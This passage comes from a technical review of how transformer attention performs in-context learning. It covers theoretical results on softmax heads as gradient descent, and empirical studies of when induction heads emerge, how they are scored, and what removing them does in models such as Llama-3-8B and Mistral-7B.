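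The first layer of their three-layer construction computes, for each token already in the sequence, how likely each of the previous m positions is to be its source. The attention logits for these positions are the logarithms of the probabilities in π. Softmax converts them back to probabilities and divides by their sum, so each candidate's attention weight equals the probability that it was the source, if all distances are equally likely beforehand. For example, if two candidates would have produced the observed token with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, they receive 75% and 25% of the attention.

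The second layer averages these shares over the sequence. The third uses the averages, r_g, as logits for its own attention over the last m tokens:

estimated λ_g = exp(β r_g) / Σₕ exp(β rₕ)

If two distances have averages of 0.6 and 0.4, and β = 5, the third layer divides its attention between them 73% to 27%. It predicts the next token by mixing the corresponding rows of π in those proportions. Attention is sharp only if the sequence strongly favours one distance.

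The formula is one step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to probabilities. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that it approximates the best possible predictor to first order. Transformers trained from scratch had similar predictions and attention patterns, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. However, the first layer compares tokens through associations stored in the weights, not by testing whether they are the same.

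### Attention in its nearly linear range

On linear regression with Gaussian inputs, trained heads may hardly favour any example. Let ℓ̄ be the average logit. If all the logits are small, exp(ℓᵢ) is approximately 1 + ℓᵢ, and so

αᵢ ≈ (1 + ℓᵢ) / (N(1 + ℓ̄)) ≈ (1/N) · (1 + ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

Each of the N examples gets about 1/N of the attention, plus a small correction proportional to its logit. Suppose the key-query matrix is ωI, so that ℓᵢ = ω xᵢ·q, and the head multiplies labels by μ. Its output is then approximately

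μȳ + (μω/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·q

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and label.

The second term is the prediction for q after one step of gradient descent on the squared-error loss (1/2N) Σ (w·(xᵢ − x̄) − yᵢ)². The step starts at w = 0, where the gradient is −(1/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄), and has size μω.

The first term, μȳ, does not depend on the query. A second head with weights −ω and −μ removes it, because the two heads' average-label terms cancel. Their gradient terms add, giving a total step size of 2μω.

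### What one head does on its own

A single head cannot cancel the average label, so it has to make a compromise. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, approximate its error for inputs with d dimensions. If the labels have variance 1 before noise of variance σ² is added, the error beyond the noise in the query's own label is about

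(1 − μω)² + (1 + σ²) · μ² · exp(dω²)/N

The factor exp(dω²)/N is the expected value of Σαᵢ² from the variance formula at the start of this section. The 1 in (1 + σ²) arises because the examples' labels also depend on parts of their inputs unrelated to the query.

The first term is small only when μ is close to 1/ω, which makes the second term proportional to exp(dω²)/ω². A very small ω requires a large μ, which amplifies the noise, while a large ω makes attention too uneven. The minimum is at ω = 1/√d, where a typical logit has a size of about 1 and the head averages over an effective N/e examples, more than a third of the prompt.

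Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches this value of ω from small positive starting weights, even with separate key and query matrices. Their theorem covers several regression problems at once, where each label depends on its own block of input coordinates. After a slow start, the head that began with the largest output weight for a label takes over predicting it, and the loss falls quickly. That head can ignore the coordinates that don't affect its label, so with one head per label and long prompts, the error is smaller than the best single head's by a factor close to the number of heads.

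### Heads in opposite pairs

When a model has more than one head for the same label, the weights ω become even smaller. The experiments in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* used 40 examples in five dimensions. A single head learned ω ≈ 0.52, fairly close to the predicted value of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Two heads learned ω ≈ 0.13 and −0.13, with output weights of about 3.5 and −3.5. In a model with four heads, one head was positive, two together acted as the negative head, and one did almost nothing. This model's predictions were nearly the same as those of the two-head model.

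For an opposite pair with 2μω = 1, the noise term becomes

(1 + σ²) · sinh(dω²) / (ω²N)

This error keeps falling as ω shrinks, approaching (1 + σ²)d/N. The lowest error for a single head with μω = 1 is e times that limit. Two heads do better because they average over nearly the same labels, so subtracting one output from the other removes much of the shared noise. Small logits with large output weights then no longer increase the error.

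The theory predicts a best step size of 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/N), which is 0.879 for this experiment. The trained pair's step size, 2μω, was 0.887. During training, ω first grew and then shrank, while the output weights kept growing. The loss is almost flat near ω = 0, which explains why ω stopped at a small positive value.

The paper proves that, among solutions with opposite heads of equal strength, the approximate loss is lowest in the limit as ω approaches zero, but it does not prove this for the exact loss. Training under the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem cannot produce pairs of opposite heads, because the starting weights are all positive and training preserves their signs.

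The exponential matters little here. Replacing exp(x) with functions such as 1 + tanh(x) or (1 + x)², while still dividing by the sum, led to step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. Only the function's slope near zero has much effect. A head that has to single out one token, however, depends on the exponential's rapid growth.

In tasks with one right token, longer prompts dilute the attention, but here each new example adds information. The softmax models, trained on prompts of 40 examples, kept improving up to the longest test prompts, which had 100. Linear attention, which uses the logits directly as weights, got worse beyond 40 examples because it had learned a scale for that prompt length.

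### Which assumption makes the difference

These regression results and the concentration proof of Huang and colleagues differ in their inputs. In both cases, the labels are linear functions of the input with new random coefficients in every prompt.

Huang and colleagues use orthonormal inputs, so each example is either a copy of the query or orthogonal to it. Only the copies help, so attention should move to them.

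Gaussian inputs never repeat, and almost every example overlaps a little with the query. Among 100 random inputs in 30 dimensions, the one closest in direction to the query typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with it, so its label alone can explain only about 20% of the variance in the answer. Concentrating attention on one example would discard most of the information, which is in the other examples.

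Chen and colleagues also cite label noise as a reason for the contrast. Noise makes averaging more valuable, but attention spreads even without it. Their predicted limit of 1/√d does not depend on the noise level σ, and attention spread in their simulation, which had no noise.

They also overstate the difference when they describe the head of Huang and colleagues as giving a few tokens most of its attention, with Σαᵢ² staying well above zero. With K equally common features, the query has about N/K copies among the N examples, and identical tokens always get equal attention, so Σαᵢ² is close to K/N. That head therefore averages too, but only over the examples that match.

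Attention can still concentrate when inputs are continuous. In the nearest-neighbour proof of Li, Cao and colleagues, inputs also never repeat, but attention narrows to one example because the target is that example's label. Concentration depends on whether the answer comes from one example or from many.

### Long prompts and the linear limit

Softmax attention can become linear even when its logits are not small. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) starts from the known result that, with infinitely many Gaussian inputs, the output is exactly linear in the query, however large the key-query weights are.

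For inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, the reason takes one line of algebra. Let u = Wq, so that an input x has the logit x·u. Multiplying the Gaussian density by the exponential of this logit gives

exp(x·u) · exp(−|x|²/2) = exp(|u|²/2) · exp(−|x − u|²/2)

The result is another Gaussian centred at u, so the average attended input is u, which is linear in q. Attention does not have to be close to uniform, because with enough examples some are always near u.

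With a finite prompt, this works only if the examples extend far enough in the direction of u. The furthest of N Gaussian inputs in any given direction is about √(2 ln N) away, or 4.3 for 10,000 examples. Chen and colleagues find that when u is much longer than this, attention saturates and falls on a few extreme examples.

Boursier and Boyer prove that the outputs and gradients of softmax attention approach those of the infinite-prompt model as prompts get longer. They use this to extend a known training result for linear attention to softmax attention. With suitable small starting weights, training a softmax layer on long enough regression prompts brings its loss as close as desired to the minimum. The result allows input directions to have different variances, which Chen and colleagues' theorem does not. The proof does not establish how long the prompts have to be.

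The infinite-prompt limit also doesn't explain why the trained weights are small, because the preference for small weights comes from having a finite number of examples. Without the noise term, any ω with μω = 1 is a solution, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, the infinite-prompt model converges to ω = d^(−1/4), compared with d^(−1/2) for a single head at finite length. In 100 dimensions, the larger value would reduce the effective number of examples to roughly N/22,000.

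In Boursier and Boyer's experiments, the training paths of softmax and linear attention became more similar as prompts got longer. Linear attention had lower error when test prompts were as long as the training prompts, although the gap narrowed with length.

Softmax attention has no such linear limit when the tokens are orthonormal. With K equally common tokens, about 1/K of the prompt matches the query at any prompt length. By the concentration formula, the weight on those matches still depends on the exponential of the match logit. So results about linear attention carry over to softmax heads that average over many Gaussian examples, but not to heads that look up a repeated token.

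## Induction heads measured in language models

In the proofs, a few numbers in the weights show whether a model has an induction head. A language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so researchers usually look for induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Stored associations don't help predict random tokens, so a model that predicts the second copy well must be using the first.

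### How researchers identify an induction head

The usual measure of an induction head is the prefix-matching score, which is calculated on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It is the average attention a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. Crosbie and Shutova calculated this score for every head in Llama-3-8B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), using 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

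This score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attended to the right token and then lowered its logit, which is the opposite of copying. A second score, logit attribution, therefore measures how much the head's output, passed directly through the model's final output matrix, raises the logit of the token to be copied.

Logit attribution leaves out what later layers do with a head's output. For example, one head in a 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. On a sentence given in English, French and German, it attended to the earlier word whose translation should come next. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers complete the translation.

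A third measure, associative recall, tests whether the whole model predicts the repeated token. Its accuracy can stay at zero while the correct token moves from last to second in the model's ranking, so this measure tends to rise slightly later than the other two.

None of these measures shows which circuit produces the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of an induction head that works differently from the one in the proofs but would also get a high prefix-matching score. An early head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and a later head attends one step after that position. The early layer therefore compares tokens and the later layer uses positions, which is the reverse of what the two-layer proofs assume.

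### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Some were small, with one to six layers, with or without feedforward networks, and others had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. This difference is larger when a model gains more from the extra context.

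In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period of training, then stayed nearly constant. A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms, and lowering the loss by 0.4 nats means giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. The change came after roughly 1 to 3 billion training tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the larger ones. For the largest models, this was 1–2% of the way through training.

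Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. The loss had been levelling off but briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in its curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The changes in individual predictions also fit how an induction head works. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

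This timing is only correlational evidence, because something else could cause both changes. For instance, the models might learn then to combine heads from different layers, which would let induction heads and many other circuits form together. The evidence is also coarser for the larger models, since Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 of each small model.

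### Testing whether induction heads cause the change

A change to the architecture provided stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1, which mixed each position's key with the previous one:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

When each key could include the preceding token without a previous-token head, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This fits the proofs, in which a single layer can match tokens once the preceding token is part of the input. It also suggests that induction heads take longer to form in ordinary training partly because the model has to learn to make the preceding token available.

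Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from trained small models, an experiment called an ablation. In models without feedforward networks, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feedforward networks, but this is weaker evidence that the heads account for most of it, because feedforward layers could contribute by interacting with attention. Olsson and colleagues did not run these ablations on the full-size models.

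| Models | Evidence that induction heads contribute | Evidence that they account for most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feedforward networks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, from correlations and known mechanisms | Medium, correlational |

These are Olsson and colleagues' own ratings. Their case for large models depends partly on how similar the training curves look at every size. But the 0.4-nat gain was about the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicted much better throughout the text. Most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, so the measure does not capture much of what large models do better.

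### Predicting when induction heads appear

The window of a few billion tokens is not a universal constant. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends on how many sequences go into each training update (the batch size, B) and how many tokens each sequence has (the context size, C). They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and added six existing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. As the emergence time, they took the point where the prefix-matching curve first bends upwards. The number of updates to that point is approximately

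U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. For B = 128 and C = 1,024, the two factors in the denominator are about 6.0 and 73.5, so induction heads should begin to form after about 1,300 updates. Doubling the context size to 2,048 lowers the number of updates to about 840. But each update then covers twice as many tokens, so total training tokens rise from about 170 million to 220 million.

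The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens correlated at 0.986. This correlation overstates the formula's precision, because both numbers contain the product B·C, which varied widely between runs. When Aoyama and colleagues used the formula to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

Adding model size to the formula did not improve it. The estimated effect of size was almost exactly zero, but the confidence interval is wide enough that going from 50 million to 7 billion parameters could still nearly halve or nearly double the emergence time. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. In addition, all the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch and context size.

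For six settings, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. The table compares the average measured times with the formula.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

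Increasing the context from 64 to 256 tokens cut the measured time to a third. The next fourfold increase cut it to about half, and the final doubling reduced it by only 11%, whereas the formula predicts 35%. The benefit of longer contexts shrinks steadily, so a formula with a fixed exponent can't fit these measurements.

The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide a rough check of the formula at a longer context. They used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, so the formula predicts emergence after roughly 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. The observed change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Some of the gap may come from the learning rate, which rose slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and from a different way of dating the change. But a gap like this would also appear if the formula exaggerates the benefit of very long contexts.

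### Why longer contexts can help or hinder

These results seem to contradict Muşat and colleagues' theorem that an induction head takes four times as long to emerge when the number of pairs in the prompt doubles.

Part of the explanation is that the two lengths measure different things. Each prompt in the theorem has one query and one matching pair, so every added pair is a distractor. A longer text gives a language model more training examples, because every position is one, and it also contains more repeated words.

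Aoyama and colleagues describe three effects of a larger context, in response to Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer prompts delay associative recall:

- Each update uses more tokens, so the gradient is less noisy.
- Each sequence contains more repetitions to learn from.
- Each match is harder to find, because it is further away and has more competitors.

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the two helpful effects level off as the context grows, and that the difficulty of finding the match eventually outweighs them. At a batch size of 128, the longest contexts appeared to delay the emergence of induction heads, though they caution that this may not hold in other settings.

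The theorem includes only the third effect. It uses the noise-free population loss, so a larger batch or more tokens per update could not speed up training. In the language models, increasing the batch from 16 to 128 sequences per update cut the emergence time by 70%, but increasing it from 128 to 512 cut the time by only a further 16%. Noise therefore seems to matter much less at large batch sizes, where the theorem's slowdown should be easiest to see. To test this directly, researchers would have to lengthen the context while holding the number of useful repetitions fixed.

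### How often a match has to be right

For repeated text to produce an induction head, tokens have to recur, and the same token has to follow them often enough. Aoyama and colleagues call these two properties frequency and reliability. In the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F

four of the ten tokens have appeared before, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F, but the second B has a new successor and the second F has none. The reliability is therefore 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

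Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. The text used word-pair statistics from real web pages and contexts of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which they fitted as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, this requires a reliability of about 0.37. At 0.9, a reliability of about 0.16 is enough.

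Reliability matters more than frequency for forming an induction head. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives the same number of repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination produced an induction head. With the second, copying the token that followed the earlier occurrence would be wrong nine times out of ten. The proofs on associative recall don't include reliability as a variable, because a match in that task always leads to the right answer.

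The fitted boundary does not hold for ordinary text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, contexts of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, less than a third of what the boundary requires. Induction heads still formed on that text, though more slowly than with longer contexts. The averages may be misleading because names and technical terms probably repeat much more reliably than common words, whereas the artificial text applied the same rates to every token.

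Aoyama and colleagues also varied the proportion of natural text passages that contained any repeated pair. More repetition led to stronger induction heads but had no statistically significant effect on when they emerged. The trend was towards earlier emergence, though, and a test with so few models could easily miss a real effect. Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition sped up learning in their experiments.

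Other properties of the data mattered mainly near the boundary. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed in only one of nine types of synthetic data. In that type, each token influenced the next, tokens in the same category had similar successors, and a few tokens were much more common than the rest. A similarly uneven distribution allowed both in-context and in-weights learning in the experiments of Chan and colleagues. When repetition was frequent and reliable, the categories and uneven frequencies made no difference.

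The prefix-matching score showed no induction heads in models trained on tokens drawn independently of the one before, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. But some of these models had high logit attribution and associative recall. They may copy in another way that prefix matching alone would not detect.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference in loss, but the term usually means few-shot learning, in which a model solves a new case after seeing several examples of the task in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova tested whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

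They selected the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each one's output with its average output on unrelated text. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, the models had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, such as X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, they had to distinguish pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). The table shows accuracy with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%.

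| Model and task | All heads intact | 1% of heads removed: induction / random | 3% of heads removed: induction / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% / 85.9% | 51.5% / 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% / 99.3% | 69.4% / 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% / 86.9% | 72.5% / 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% / 94.6% | 89.1% / 96.3% |

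In Llama-3-8B, 1% of the heads is about ten, and removing them took away most of what the model had learned from the letter examples. The effects were smaller in InternLM2-20B but still clearly larger than the effects of removing random heads.

On language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over having none. Removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads reduced this benefit by 64% when the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, while removing random heads reduced it by 12%. In sentiment classification, removing the induction heads made the model do worse with ten examples than with none. In hate speech detection, however, removing random heads did at least as much harm.

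Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama, this hurt performance about as much as removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it hurt more. They conclude that the heads work by matching and copying.

That conclusion is stronger than the letter task supports. A colon comes before every label, including the one the model must predict, so the block stopped these heads from attending to any label at the final colon. An exact match on the colon would lead equally to every label, so some part of the model must compare the sequences to answer correctly, as the heads Gao and Gao studied compare the classes of sentences. The experiment shows that the heads need access to the labels, but not how the model chooses the right one.

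### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads rather than induction heads. Researchers can extract a function vector, a summary of a task such as finding a word's antonym, from the outputs of these heads. Adding it to the model's internal activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

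To find the heads that carry these vectors, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompts no longer showed the task, and inserted the head's average output. A head has a high function-vector score if inserting its average output restores much of the probability of the correct answer.

They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by one score had none in common with the top 2% by the other. In the other five models, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching.

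Because of this relationship, removing induction heads can also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations but kept any head in the top 2% for the other score. In models with over a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads that were not strong induction heads still reduced it considerably. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

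By contrast, removing induction heads affected the loss measure of Olsson and colleagues more than removing function-vector heads did in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The original and newer findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two measures capture different abilities. A model can be good at predicting repeated names late in a document without being good at inferring a task from ten examples.

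The relationship between the scores may also explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who didn't check whether their induction heads had high function-vector scores. But the two studies used different models and tasks. Crosbie and Shutova's labels "Foo" and "Bar" have no connection to the letter patterns, so a model can only learn them from the prompt. A model could already know many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks from training, in which case the examples mainly have to show which task to perform. Matching may therefore be more important for new labels than for familiar tasks.

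A head could also fit both categories, because the prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, while the function-vector score measures its effect on the answer. A head could produce a function vector by finding examples that are similar in meaning, and a test on random tokens would not detect this kind of matching. The results show that heads specialized in exact matching are rarely essential for few-shot learning in the larger models, but looser kinds of matching could still play a role.

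### Whether induction heads help other heads form

Few-shot learning may depend on induction heads early in training, even if it no longer does in trained models. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads were present by about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when the induction heads appeared and continued to rise as the function-vector heads developed.

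Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high prefix-matching scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that a head first learns induction, copying what followed an exact match, and that this helps it later learn a more abstract operation.

The paper also considers whether these heads combine induction with another mechanism. This would explain why the scores are related, but not why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance so much. Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so induction can't be a necessary first stage for all of them.

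A fall in a head's prefix-matching score is also ambiguous, because the score depends on the whole circuit, not just on that head. In the small model of Singh and colleagues, second-layer heads stopped matching mainly because the first layer had changed. A head in Pythia could lose its high score because an earlier layer stopped providing the previous token. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a better test of whether function-vector heads need them, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

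Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction heads instead. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or mixed with sequences of 20 random tokens followed by their exact repeat. They added these sequences often at first and then less and less.

In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers when the training data included the repeats, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At the largest size, the repeats did not strengthen induction. The model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks in its induction scores and did better on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the next item in a series.

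Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks.

| Model size | Natural text only: induction / random heads removed | With repeated random tokens: induction / random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% / +17.0% | −4.9% / +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% / −4.2% | −10.3% / +3.8% |
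| 1 billion | −19.5% / −4.0% | −14.5% / −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text depended more on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the repeats in the other models' training data led those models to spread this function over several heads, so losing one did less harm. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a gain of 17%, which shows how noisy these measurements can be.

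If induction heads were a bottleneck for learning other skills, earlier matching might be expected to help. These results give little support to that idea, but they are a weak test of it because the repeats replaced some natural text, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text less well at every size. Sabry and Belz also examined only fully trained models and did not measure function-vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may have been both induction heads and function-vector heads.

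### How much attention goes to exact matches

In ordinary prose, exact matches receive only a small part of a model's attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in 2,048-token passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to attention sinks. Of the rest, half went to the nearest 64 tokens, and only 1.7% (about 0.7% of all attention) went to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token.

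Matching can be important even if it accounts for a small share of total attention, because a few heads do most of it. One head in the middle of the model gave about half of its non-sink attention to tokens that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. Crosbie and Shutova also found that ablating ten heads can have a large effect on some tasks.

Oskin also measured how attention changes when more than one token matches. When only the current token matched an earlier one, the token after that earlier copy received 1.7 times the attention that heads usually gave to tokens at that distance. This rose to 3.8 times when the last two tokens matched and 4.6 times when three or more did. Of the 107 heads that responded most strongly to one-token matches, 101 gave clearly more attention to longer matches.

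This agrees with D'Angelo and colleagues' finding that induction heads can combine matches of different lengths, but the numbers don't follow their simplest formula. Under that formula, each additional matching token would multiply attention by the same factor, but attention grew by a factor of 2.2 from one matching token to two and only 1.2 from two to three. In the head with the strongest response, attention rose from 21 times the usual level with one matching token to 176 times with two, then fell to 147 times with three. Averages over different heads and contexts can hide a simple rule, but these figures establish only that longer matches generally get more attention.

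Mistral's heads also use information that exact matching ignores. Oskin identified 16 heads whose selection among earlier copies of the current token was especially useful for predicting the model's next word. In about a tenth of the cases where these heads pointed to a word, they led to the right prediction while a rule based on the longest exact match did not. In roughly four-fifths of those cases, the word before the copy they attended to differed from the word before the current token. That copy usually came from the same scene or referred to the same person or thing. After "to pay the", for example, the heads attended to "to tell the" in an earlier scene about a carriage, where the next word was "coach".

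With orthonormal token vectors, as in most of the proofs, a head that compares only single tokens would match every earlier copy of "the" equally well. Mistral's heads appear to distinguish these copies by comparing representations of the surrounding text. Oskin did not remove any heads, so the measurements show how attention and predictions are related but not how much the model depends on these heads.
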